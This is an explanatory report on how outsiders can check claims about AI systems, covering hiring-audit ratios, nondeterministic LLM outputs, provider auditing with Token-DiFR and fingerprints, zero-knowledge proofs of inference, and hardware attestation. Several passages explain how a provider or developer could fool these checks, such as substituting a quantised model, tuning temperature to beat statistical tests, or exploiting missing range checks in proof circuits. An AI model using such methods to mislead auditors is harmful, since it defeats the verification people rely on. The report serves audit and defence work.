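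For tools that give scores, the audit reports the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss large differences near the top. Suppose two groups have the same average score, but the standard deviation of group B's scores is 0.8 times that of group A's. Half of each group is above the median, so the ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only people whose scores would put them in the top 5 per cent of group A, 2 per cent of group B qualifies, and the ratio is 0.4.

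Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published by November 2024, and 53 per cent of them had at least one ratio below 0.8. An earlier study had found 96 per cent of 386 ratios above 0.8. The two results are compatible because an audit can report dozens of ratios, and a single low one places it among the 53 per cent. Some low values will be due to chance. If a tool truly selects 30 per cent of every group, a group of 20 applicants has a 24 per cent chance of a ratio below 0.8. The law lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data, which avoids some of these false alarms but often leaves Native American and Pacific Islander applicants without any results.

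The data behind the ratios were often poor. In 83 per cent of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants. Where audits disclosed how many, Gerchick and colleagues found that 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under their extreme limits. If the unlabelled applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure fell to 28 per cent. The law also allows auditors to pool data from several employers, so a published ratio may include few or none of the applicants to the company that posts it. Some audits used invented data, including randomly generated scores, which would make almost any tool look fair.

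According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the state comptroller concluded in December 2025 that the city's enforcement of the law was "ineffective", citing poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews. The department now has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to expect it to be more aggressive in its enforcement generally.

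## Can an AI system's outputs be reproduced and checked?

If a hiring tool gives the same CV different scores on different days, a second auditor may be unable to confirm the first auditor's selection rates. The last of the five claims that Brundage and colleagues list is that a system gives repeatable or reproducible results. Developers use those words to mean at least four different things.

| What someone repeats | What stays the same | What counts as success |
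|---|---|---|
| One output | Model, input, settings and random seed | The same text, or the same bits |
| An evaluation | Model, test questions and scoring rules | The same score, within a stated margin |
| The training of a model | Code, data, order of the data and random seeds | The same parameters |
| A finding | The effect that the finding describes | The effect appears again with new data or models |

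A random seed is a number from which a computer generates its "random" choices, so the same seed gives the same choices.

A developer can reproduce one aspect of a result without reproducing another. A chatbot may word its answers differently every time and still score 80 per cent on every run of a test. When Recht and colleagues tested ImageNet models on newly collected images, the models' accuracy fell but their ranking stayed mostly the same.

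A claim that an AI system's output can be reproduced has to name the hardware. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes a training run that outsiders can audit, distinguishes determinism from bitwise reproducibility. A deterministic computation gives the same result every time on the same machine, while a bitwise reproducible one gives the same result, to the last bit, on different hardware too.

### Why the order of addition matters

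The rounding that can undermine a robustness proof also makes outputs vary. The common 64-bit floating-point format, in which computers store fractions, keeps only about 16 digits. Near 10²⁰, neighbouring numbers in this format are 16,384 apart, so adding 0.1 has no effect:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes adding eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The numbers were four values between 10⁻¹⁰ and 1 and their negatives, so the exact sum is zero, but the computer produced 102 different results depending on the order.

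A language model adds up long lists of numbers for every token it generates, and the results can vary between runs. Thinking Machines Lab shows that they usually vary because the server gives the graphics processor (GPU) a different set of requests to process each time. The unpredictable order in which the GPU's cores finish their work is rarely the cause, though many people have assumed it is. A GPU that multiplies the same two matrices 1,000 times gets the same bits every time.

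### From server load to a different answer

A user can set a model's temperature to zero, which means that it always picks the token with the highest score. The answer should then be the same every time, but on a shared server it often changes:

1. The server processes requests that arrive at about the same time as one batch. The busier the server, the larger the batch.
2. Kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU, divide up long sums according to the size of the batch. With few requests, a kernel may split a sum of 1,000 terms into four parts to keep more cores busy. With many requests, one core may add all 1,000 terms.
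3. The new order of addition changes the rounding, so the scores of the possible next tokens change slightly.
4. If two tokens were almost tied, the other one may now win.
5. The model continues from the token it picked, so the rest of the answer can change completely.

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B, an open model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and eight gave it as "New York City".

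In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. They ran 350 requests one at a time, then repeated them on a busy server. Typically, the two outputs matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, and hardly any tokens matched after it.

Two tokens are most likely to be nearly tied when the model gives no token a high probability. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities changed when a question was batched with different questions. In four models, on NVIDIA and Huawei chips, probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied significantly, while those close to 0 or 1 varied much less. A short answer made up of high-probability tokens is therefore likely to be the same when the model is run again, while a long essay is unlikely to be.

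*Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested SGLang, a widely used program for running language models on servers. Changing only the load on the server changed the answers to 33 of the 1,319 problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The score would have fallen by 2.5 percentage points if all 33 answers had gone from right to wrong, though changes in opposite directions would partly cancel out. An auditor who wants to detect a one-point difference between two versions of a model has to remove this variation or measure it by running the test several times.

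### Fixing the order of the sums

A kernel is batch-invariant if its output for a request is the same, bit for bit, whatever else is in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels for the three operations in a language model that add up long lists of numbers. The new kernels can divide a sum differently depending on its length, but not on the batch. For attention, which sums over all the earlier tokens, the kernel fixes the size of each part instead of the number of parts, so a sum of 1,000 terms always becomes three parts of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

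Fixed kernels are slower, partly because some cores are idle when the batch is small. The whole batch has to use them even if only one request needs a repeatable answer, so every request slows down. With 11 requests running at once, Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens per second in SGLang's normal mode and about 415 when one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer.

LLM-42, the system that Gond and colleagues built, avoids this by generating text with the fast kernels and correcting it afterwards:

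1. The server processes the prompt separately, in a way that doesn't depend on other requests.
2. It generates a few dozen tokens at full speed, in an ordinary batch, but doesn't show them to the user yet.
3. It recomputes those tokens in a pass of a fixed size, so that the order of addition is always the same.
4. If all the tokens match, it releases them. Otherwise it keeps the tokens before the first mismatch, takes the recomputed token at that position, discards the rest and continues from there.

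The recomputation takes relatively little time because a GPU can check many existing tokens at once but must generate new ones one at a time. The system also replaces the fast run's stored intermediate results, which could otherwise affect later tokens. Each pass yields at least one final token, so the system can't get stuck. When one request in 11 had to be repeatable, LLM-42 generated 911 tokens per second.

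When every request had to be repeatable, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight offline tests and 6 per cent slower in the other. At worst, it recomputed 11 per cent of the tokens. Gond and colleagues measured speed only on Llama-3.1-8B. Their prototype also pauses all requests during each check and can't reuse stored work from earlier turns of a conversation.

Xin and colleagues' system, Detent, keeps the fast kernels and changes how the server chooses between them. Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, but the server picks a different one, or different settings, when the batch changes. Detent analyses the selection rules to find the smallest set of values it needs to fix, and fixes them before the server starts. The operator has to tune these values to the expected traffic, because values tuned for other traffic can make the server take 4.17 times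 as long. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to a standard shape, because most kernels treat a token the same way wherever it is in a batch of a given shape.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports the overhead of an early version of SGLang's deterministic mode. The table compares each method with normal operation on the same hardware. The tests used different models and workloads, so only figures from the same source are directly comparable.

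| Source | Method | Model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Batch-invariant kernels in vLLM | Qwen3-8B | 62% more time |
| LMSYS | SGLang's deterministic mode, September 2025 | Qwen3-8B | 34% more time on average |
| Gond and colleagues | SGLang's deterministic mode, one request in 11 | Llama-3.1-8B | 55% fewer tokens per second |
| Gond and colleagues | LLM-42, one request in 11 | Llama-3.1-8B | 2% fewer tokens per second |
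| Xin and colleagues | Deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang | Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B | 67% to 930% more time per token |
| Xin and colleagues | Detent | Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-30B | 4% to 17% more time per token |

### How reliable are the deterministic modes?

SGLang and its main open-source rival, vLLM, both offer a deterministic mode that an operator can switch on with one setting. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* still describes its version as in beta. The page lists the models on which the developers have validated the feature and warns that others may not work.

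*Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) shows why vLLM's list of models matters. The paper compared raw token scores bit for bit while varying the batch, how the server split long prompts, and its reuse of stored results. On Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's deterministic mode passed all 784 comparisons. On Gemma 3 4B, which isn't on the list, every deterministic configuration of both programs had mismatches in every category of test.

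In one Llama test, Qin and colleagues generated text token by token, then fed the finished text back in and compared the scores. When SGLang used one of its attention kernels, the scores matched in only 3 of 384 cases, although it had passed every test that varied the batch. An auditor who checks a finished text in a single pass would make the same comparison and could mistake a rounding difference for cheating.

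Qin and colleagues built Vosti, a server program with a mathematical proof of determinism. One part of the proof shows that scheduling and stored results can't change the scores if the kernels behave as specified, and the other part shows that the kernels do. The proof still relies on the compiler to turn the kernels into GPU instructions correctly. When the work was mostly generating text, Vosti was about as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant mode or faster, but slower than SGLang's deterministic mode.

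New kernels can bring the problem back. AI agents now write many GPU kernels, and developers usually test these for speed and approximate correctness. Bao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *God Does Not Play Dice*, examined 83 published AI-written kernels for which batch invariance is a meaningful requirement and found that 19 violated it. When they added batch-invariance checks to the agents' testing, the share of kernels that passed rose from 67.6 to 91.9 per cent.

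### What still varies between machines

Batch-invariant kernels don't ensure that different types of GPU produce identical results, because each type may divide a sum differently. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows what an auditor has to hold constant. Repeated runs on the same inputs gave identical bits once the researchers fixed the GPU model, the software versions, the number format and kernel, and the number of GPUs sharing the work. Some models with parameters stored as small integers were exceptions, which the researchers traced to particular kernels.

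Other researchers are trying to make models produce the same outputs on different hardware. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes a replacement for a model's linear layers, which do most of its matrix multiplication. The new layers produced bit-identical results on three generations of NVIDIA GPUs. Attention and the other parts of the model can still produce different results on different GPUs, so this doesn't yet make a whole model's answers identical.

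### Repeating the training of a model

Retraining a model exactly is harder, because a small early difference affects every later step. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), such small differences alone can cause two runs of the same configuration to produce meaningfully different models. A retrained model may get individual examples wrong that the original got right.

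Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, says that reproducing a model requires the same code, data, training settings, random numbers, software and hardware. Fixing the seed isn't enough to fix the random numbers, because they also depend on how the system schedules work across many machines. Hatta cites earlier work that recorded and replayed these choices to reproduce six open-source models and one commercial model exactly.

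Developers have reasons besides verification to want repeatable arithmetic. In reinforcement learning, one program generates answers and another uses them to adjust the model. If the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same tokens, training can collapse, as it did in one of Xin and colleagues' runs with standard settings. LMSYS reports two reinforcement-learning runs on Qwen3-8B with identical training curves, but the developers had to return to an older attention kernel and turn on deterministic settings in several programs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a large Chinese model, describes batch-invariant and deterministic kernels for all of the model's training and use.

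Few auditors could afford to retrain a large model. *OPEN-1B* offers a cheaper check, a tool that audits any single step of the training run on NVIDIA GPUs, ordinary processors or Apple computers. Rechecking 299 random steps would very likely expose tampering with 1 per cent of all steps, but tampering with a single step out of 100,000 would probably go undetected.

Rechecking a training step also requires its data, which many developers can't legally share. Hatta explains that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI therefore requires only enough information about the data to build a "substantially equivalent" system. This information may be enough to test whether a finding holds up, but it can't show that the published parameters came from the described training.

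### Checking an answer without repeating it exactly

Customers often use an open model through a company that runs it for them, and they seldom know which hardware it uses. The company can save money by storing the model's parameters with fewer bits (quantisation), which can make the model's answers worse. The company can also make mistakes. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks and stopped its software from picking the most likely tokens. Some users who wrote in English received answers containing Thai or Chinese characters.

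Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, tests whether the differences between two runs are small enough to come from rounding. It relies on the way that common server software picks tokens. The model gives each token i a score ℓᵢ. The software adds random noise gᵢ, multiplied by the temperature T, and picks the token with the highest total:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T × gᵢ.

The seed determines the noise, so an auditor who knows the seed can recompute each choice:

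1. The provider returns a text and states the model, settings and seed that it used.
2. The auditor runs a trusted copy of the model over the whole text in one pass, which gives the scores at every position.
3. The auditor adds the same noise and finds the token with the highest total.
4. The auditor subtracts the total of the provider's token from that highest total. The gap is zero if the tokens match.
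5. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with averages from honest runs.

Suppose the auditor's totals are 5.3 for "New", 5.2 for "Queens" and 1.5 for "Boston". If the provider's text has "Queens", the gap from the highest total is 0.1, which rounding could explain. If it has "Boston", the gap is 3.8.

Karvonen and colleagues report a match rate of over 98 per cent between an honest provider and the auditor. For one of their models, Qwen3-30B, the rate was lower in some honest set-ups: 97 per cent on a different type of GPU and 95 per cent with different server software. Models quantised to 4 bits still matched 92 or 93 per cent of the time, so the auditor needs many tokens to distinguish them from an honest provider's model.

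The researchers measured detection by ROC-AUC, which here is the probability that a batch of tokens from a faulty set-up gets a worse score than an honest batch. With 300 tokens from Qwen3-30B, Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantisation with a ROC-AUC of 0.999. When they counted only thresholds with at most 1 per cent false alarms, the figure was 0.977 with 300 tokens and 1.000 with 1,000 tokens.

Smaller changes were harder to detect. When the honest runs came from several types of hardware, Token-DiFR couldn't reliably tell a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 on Qwen3-30B, even with 10,000 tokens. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it did no better than guessing. It also missed a bug that picked randomly between the two most likely tokens 1 per cent of the time, though a version that gives more weight to rare, large gaps detected it. When the auditor used the same hardware and software as the provider,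 a few thousand tokens were enough to detect both.

Someone also has to decide which differences are acceptable. With one widely used program, Qwen3-30B's scores differed from the reference about as much as when the server stored intermediate results in only 8 bits. Karvonen and colleagues left that program out of their main set of honest runs for this model. An auditor who included it would have raised fewer false alarms but missed more real changes.

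At temperature zero there is no noise, so the auditor doesn't need a seed. In November 2025 the researchers used this to check five companies that ran Llama-3.1-8B, with about 500,000 tokens from each. The results for Groq and SiliconFlow were consistent with what the companies advertised. Those for Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt format, which probably explains much of their difference, so the result doesn't show that their answers were worse. A dishonest company could pass such a check by running the full model only for requests at temperature zero.

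### Fingerprints and black-box tests

If the provider cooperates, it can send an activation fingerprint with each answer as extra evidence. The fingerprint is a short summary of the values inside the model as it processes a token. In Activation-DiFR, the provider and the auditor use the same random projection to compress thousands of these values into a few numbers, then measure how far apart their results are. Two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly, because the internal values differ even when the chosen tokens match. An earlier method, TOPLOC, sends the largest values from the last layer. Activation-DiFR was as accurate as TOPLOC with 25 to 75 per cent less data.

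A fingerprint shows that the right model processed the text, but not that the model generated it. A provider could generate an answer with a cheaper model and then run the right model over it to produce valid fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues argue that this would cost as much as honest service, but they also report that a model often processes finished text three to five times as fast as it generates new text, so cheating could still save money.

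Black-box tests of model equality don't require seeds or fingerprints. The auditor sends the same prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether the two sets of answers could come from the same distribution. One such test, by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, measures how similar the answers are within each set and between the sets. If the provider uses the same model, answers should on average be as similar between the sets as within each set.

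Another test, the rank-based uniformity test, takes one answer from the provider for each prompt and typically 100 from the trusted copy. It ranks the provider's answer among the others by their probability under the model. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely. According to Karvonen and colleagues, this test couldn't reliably detect 8-bit quantisation.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Evidence needed | Main weakness |
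|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repetition | The model, the seed and a matching set-up | One answer | A harmless difference in hardware can cause a mismatch |
| Token-DiFR | The model and the seed | Hundreds to thousands of tokens | Can miss very small changes if the hardware varies |
| Activation fingerprints | The model and extra data from the provider | A few tokens | The text may come from another source |
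| Model equality tests | Answers from a trusted copy | Many answers | Many different processes can produce similar statistics |

Some black-box checks are also easy to cheat because they are statistical. A simple one measures the average likelihood that the trusted model assigns to the provider's tokens. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, a provider with a quantised model could adjust its temperature until this average looked right, and detection fell almost to chance. Token-DiFR still caught the change, because the seed leaves the provider almost no choice of tokens.

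For a closed model, only the developer can run Token-DiFR or check fingerprints, because both require the model's parameters. Zero-knowledge proofs can remove that requirement, but they are currently far too slow for everyday use of large models.

### What a repeatable result establishes

Qin and colleagues point out that a system can meet their definition of determinism while producing the wrong tokens. A loan model that refuses everyone gives repeatable decisions, and so does one that has learned a manager's prejudice. Repeatability makes such faults easier to study because an auditor can change one entry on an application and know that any change in the decision came from that entry.

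Fixing the seed can also hide failures. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to a question with 1 per cent of seeds. An auditor who asks the question 1,000 times with the same seed on a deterministic server will get 1,000 identical answers, which amount to a single observation. To estimate the failure rate, the auditor has to use a new seed for each run, and record every seed so that somebody else can repeat any run.

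Anyone repeating a test needs the model as well as the published prompts and seeds. Hatta notes that a company that offers a model only through its own servers can change it or withdraw the service. If that happens before anyone repeats the test, other researchers can still rescore the saved answers, but they can't find out whether the original model would give those answers again.

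## How can an outsider check a claim about a secret model?

Token-DiFR recomputes a provider's tokens from the random seed, which works only for an auditor who has the model's parameters. Many developers keep these parameters secret because a competitor could use them to copy the product. A bank may also be unable to hand over the loan applications it used to test its model. An outsider can still ask for a cryptographic proof of the computation, rely on a processor that signs a record of what it ran, or recheck a random part of the developer's results.

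### Fixing the model with a commitment

A developer who can change the model during an audit could answer each question with whichever version does best on it. To prevent this, the developer first publishes a commitment, a cryptographic value that fixes the model without revealing it. The simplest way to make one is to join a long random string to the model file and run the result through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. The common hash function SHA-256 produces a 256-bit fingerprint.

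A commitment is binding if the developer cannot find a second model that fits the same fingerprint. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) requires this of any protocol that checks the answers of a committed model. A commitment is hiding if it reveals nothing about the model, which is the purpose of the random string. Without the string, an auditor who suspected that the secret model was a well-known open one could hash the open model and compare the result with the fingerprint.

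Developers usually hash a large model in pieces, using a structure called a Merkle tree. They hash each piece, then repeatedly hash the results in pairs until a single value is left. To show that one of 32 pieces belongs to the committed model, the developer needs to supply only five other hashes.

### The steps of an accuracy audit

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes a protocol by Kang and colleagues for checking a secret model's accuracy:

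1. The developer commits to the model.
2. The auditor commits to a test set and then reveals it.
3. The developer runs the committed model on the test set and produces a proof that its accuracy reaches the claimed level.
4. The auditor checks the proof against the commitment, the test set and the claimed accuracy. A developer who fails or refuses to produce a proof forfeits a deposit.

The developer must commit to the model before seeing the test set, because otherwise they could commit to one that had memorised the answers. Even with this order, the proof covers only accuracy on that test set.

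The proof needs three properties, which *ZKBoost* (2026) defines for the related task of proving how a developer trained a model. The first two, which any test needs, are completeness (an honest developer can always convince the auditor) and soundness (a false claim fails except with negligible probability). The third is zero knowledge, which means that the auditor learns nothing from the proof except that the claim is true. The usual test of zero knowledge is whether somebody who lacked the model but knew the auditor's random questions in advance could produce messages that look just like the developer's. If so, the messages cannot contain anything about the model.

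The result itself still reveals a little. A pass or a fail reveals at most one bit of information, so ten results every quarter reveal at most 40 bits in a year. Publishing exact scores reveals more.

### Turning a model into equations

The proof is about equations between whole numbers, so the developer translates the model into an arithmetic circuit, a list of additions and multiplications. The numbers wrap round at a large prime, as hours wrap round at 12, so they always stay below it.

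The circuit stores fractions as whole numbers, for example 0.25 as 64 units of 1/256. The product of two such numbers is in units of 1/65,536, so the circuit has to divide it by 256 and round, but it has no operation for division. As *Sound Debloating of Redundant Checks in Zero-Knowledge Machine-Learning Circuits* (2026) explains, the developer supplies a quotient q and a remainder r instead, and the circuit checks that

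v = qB + r,

where v is the number to divide and B is the divisor.

Suppose the prime is 97 and the developer has to divide 57 by 10. The right answer is q = 5 and r = 7. But q = 93 and r = 0 also satisfy the equation, because 930 and 57 differ by 9 × 97. A dishonest developer could use this to pass a wrong number to the next layer. The circuit must also check that q and r lie within their proper ranges. If one of these range checks is missing, the developer can prove results that the committed model would never give.

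The auditor also needs to check the equations without repeating the whole computation. Most of the work in a language model is multiplying large matrices. To check that A × B = C, an auditor can choose a random vector x and compare A(Bx) with Cx. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, this takes about three million multiplications instead of a billion. If the arithmetic is done modulo a prime p and even one entry of C is wrong, the two results match with a probability of at most one in p.

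Proof systems apply the same idea to numbers that the auditor cannot see. The developer commits to the intermediate values of the computation and then answers random questions about combinations of them. In practice, the developer usually derives these questions from a hash of its earlier messages, so it can produce the proof alone and anyone can check it later.

### What quantisation changes

A proof needs a function with exactly one right result for each input. Floating-point rounding can make results vary, so the developer usually replaces the model with a quantised version that calculates in whole numbers. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that the output of the circuit used for the proof can differ from the original model's.

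*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) compared a whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, with the original. The two versions had the same top choice for the next token at 86.3 per cent of positions in a standard collection of texts. The whole-number version's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3 per cent higher. Two newer Qwen3 models lost at most 1.6 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 1.7 points on GSM8K, a mathematics test.

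If the developer proves a score for the whole-number model but serves customers the floating-point original, the auditor has a proof about a closely related model rather than the product itself. The developer can avoid this by serving the whole-number version. For a single request, Solberg's server program generated 27.5 tokens per second, compared with 21.0 for the 16-bit original. With 32 requests at once, it reached 79 per cent of the speed of an 8-bit floating-point version.

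*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) leaves the served model unchanged and proves that each result in a random sample of its calculations is within normal rounding error. The guarantee is looser, and with the default settings a provider could skip just under half of the computation for every response and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

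### How long a proof takes

Generating proofs used to be far too slow for large models. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that needed 2,646 seconds per token for a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. Another system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to prove one pass of the 13-billion-parameter version. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) still reports 104 seconds for a 16-token input to GPT-2 Small, though that was on ordinary processor cores.

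Solberg's Sable and Anthropic's FlashProve, both from 2026, are much faster. The time for FlashProve in the table follows from the speed Solberg quotes, about 111 tokens per second. The systems ran on different hardware, so the figures show only the rough scale of progress.

| System | Model | Work proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | One pass of the model | 803 s on one GPU |
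| DeepProve, in *Bits Under ZK-LLM* | GPT-2 Small, 124 million parameters | 16 tokens | 104 s on 32 processor threads |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s on one GPU |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active per token | 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | About 220 s on one GPU |

A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the computation it covers and costs 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. An audit with 1,000 prompts of that length would take about 26 hours on one GPU and cost about $64. Song puts FlashProve's proving time per GPU at 71 to 93 times the time a normal deployment needs to read the same text.

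Sable's proofs are sound but not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the parameters, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them all. Sable therefore suits open models, whose parameters are already public. FlashProve hides the parameters, but by default each of its proofs covers only one token, the most likely one after a given text. It also does not check random sampling, so a provider could interfere with that step. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the sampling and where the reply stops.

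The developer must also commit to the model in a form that the proof system can use. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) measured this step at 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, or about half an hour for a model with 13 billion. A Sable commitment can be reused for any number of proofs, but a FlashProve commitment can be used for at most 688,127 batches because it must keep the parameters hidden.

A single proof for a whole model also takes a lot of memory. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses a separate proof for each layer, which includes commitments to the layer's input and output. The auditor checks every proof and checks that each layer's output commitment matches the next layer's input commitment. Without the second check, the developer could give valid proofs for layers that were run on unrelated numbers. For functions that are hard to express as additions and multiplications, such as exponentials, the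 circuit looks up the result in a table with 65,536 entries.

The proofs for a 12-layer model are about 83 kilobytes and hide both the parameters and the intermediate values. Wang measured complete layers only up to a width of 128 numbers per token, where one layer took 94 seconds without a GPU. For GPT-2 Small's width of 768, Wang projects 68 seconds per layer on a GPU, which would mean about 14 minutes for the whole model.

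To save time, an auditor could check only some of a model's layers. Wang suggests checking those whose errors would affect the output most, but a developer who can guess which layers will be checked can cheat in the others. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves that randomly sampled layers were computed correctly. Its method has been tried on a Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters, though in only one run.

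### A fair-lending audit in 32 proofs

Much smaller models make many regulated decisions, and a full audit of these takes minutes. *ZK-SR117* (Uddin, Orpita and colleagues, August 2026) describes a system that proves a mortgage model's parity gap, the difference between two groups' approval rates. The model is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability. Its four inputs are income, loan amount, debt relative to income, and loan relative to the property's value. The researchers trained it on American mortgage applications from 2022 and held back 102,477 others for testing.

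The audit proceeds as follows:

1. A published value determines which 32,768 of the held-back records to use. The sample contains 6,166 non-white and 26,602 white applicants, in line with their shares of the full set.
2. The bank divides the sample into 32 batches of 1,024 records.
3. For each batch, it runs the model inside the circuit and proves the counts needed to work out each group's approval rate.
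4. Anyone can add up the counts from the 32 proofs and calculate the gap.

The researchers used batches because larger circuits failed. When a single circuit added up 8,192 records, the total exceeded the range the circuit could handle, and the result was wrong by an average of 98 per cent.

Each proof took about four seconds, so all 32 took about two minutes. Checking them took less than two seconds. The proved gap was 0.0624, compared with a true value of 0.0653 for all the held-back records. Random samples of this size usually give a gap between 0.0545 and 0.0769, so sampling alone could explain the difference. The researchers also proved the model's calibration error. In that result, the circuit's arithmetic was off by 0.0004, and the sample differed from the full set by 0.0019.

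Cryptography does not reduce the sample that an auditor needs. Uddin and colleagues simulated a test that flags a model if its gap is significantly above 5 points. The test detected a true gap of 7 points only 13 per cent of the time with 1,024 records, and 89 per cent with 32,768.

One batch in the audit did not finish, even with a limit of 300 seconds. It contained a loan-to-value ratio about 2,900 standard deviations above the average, probably a code for missing data that nobody had removed. After the researchers capped every input at the 0.5th and 99.5th percentiles of the training data, all 32 proofs worked, and the gap across the held-back records fell from 9.1 to 6.5 points.

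Uddin and colleagues blame that one record for distorting the model, but it was held back from training, and one record in 102,477 can hardly change the gap by itself. Similar errors in the training data, or the capping itself, are more likely causes. In either case, the cryptography did not reveal the problem. The researchers had already proved a gap for the uncorrected model on a smaller sample, and they noticed the problem later only because a batch timed out. A rule for cleaning data can also change the gap by more than two points, so the bank and the regulator have to agree on the rule before anyone draws the sample.

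The prototype leaves out some of the protection in its design, as the researchers acknowledge. The value that selected the sample was a fixed text, so a bank could have known in advance which records it would pick. Uddin and colleagues propose taking the value from a public source of randomness on dates fixed in advance, because examiners who could choose the date could wait for a value that favoured a particular bank. The bank also does not commit to the full pool of records, so it could remove unfavourable ones.

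There is also no separate commitment to the model; its parameters are built into the key that the auditor uses to check the proofs. This does tie each proof to one version of the model, and a proof failed when the researchers checked it against the key for a retrained model. The software they used cannot yet handle gradient-boosted trees, a type of model lenders use widely.

### Attestation by protected hardware

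Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that other software on the machine, including the operating system, cannot read or alter. The processor can sign an attestation of which software ran there. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, used this to check claims about language models. Their system runs on Intel's TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine, together with an NVIDIA H100 GPU. To attest a test score, it works as follows:

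1. The processor starts the protected virtual machine and records a hash of its software.
2. The person requesting the test names the model, the test set and the program to run, and adds a random number to show that the result is new.
3. The protected software loads and hashes the model and the test data, then runs the test. The GPU supplies its own attestation of its hardware and settings.
4. The software hashes the score and puts all the hashes and the random number into a report, which the processor authenticates with a secret key.
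5. A separate protected program checks the report and signs it.
6. The auditor checks the signature and the random number, and compares the hashes with reference values, including ones from Intel and NVIDIA.

The auditor sees the score and the hashes but not the model. A matching hash shows only that the expected program ran, so someone must also inspect that program to learn what it does.

PAL\*M can attest to how a developer prepared a dataset, how it trained, fine-tuned or quantised a model, and how the model answered a question or took part in a conversation. Auditors can combine these attestations. For example, one might show that a model was fine-tuned on a certain dataset, and another that the same model gave a particular answer.

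Training data are often too large for protected memory and have to stay on a disk, where the machine's owner could change them. The training program also reads them in random order, so an ordinary hash would differ each time. As the program reads each record, PAL\*M therefore hashes it together with its position in the dataset, and multiplies the hashes modulo a large prime. The product is the same whatever order the records are read in, but it changes if a record is replaced or repeated.

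The extra time depends mainly on how much there is to hash compared with the rest of the work.

| Task | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2, data on disk | 401 min | 425 min |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, data on disk | 258 min | 262 min |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, data on disk | 7.8 min | 8.8 min |
| Calculating statistics of a large text collection, data on disk | 332 min | 577 min |
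| One answer from Llama-3.1-8B | 14.5 s | 43.3 s |
| A conversation of 50 questions with Llama-3.1-8B | 227 s | 256 s |

A single answer takes three times as long because the system first has to hash 15 gigabytes of parameters. It does this only once per conversation. Chantasantitam and colleagues give the overhead as a share of the total time, so they report 66 per cent for the single answer, while the table shows an increase of almost 200 per cent. Both columns include the overhead of running in protected mode.

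The auditor must trust that Intel and NVIDIA built the hardware correctly and keep the signing keys secret. Chantasantitam and colleagues used Tamarin, a tool for analysing security protocols, to prove that an attacker who controls the rest of the machine and the network cannot forge an attestation. The proof assumes that the hardware works as described. It does not cover side channels, which leak secrets through timing or power use, or physical attacks, such as attaching a device to the memory connections or swapping the GPU.

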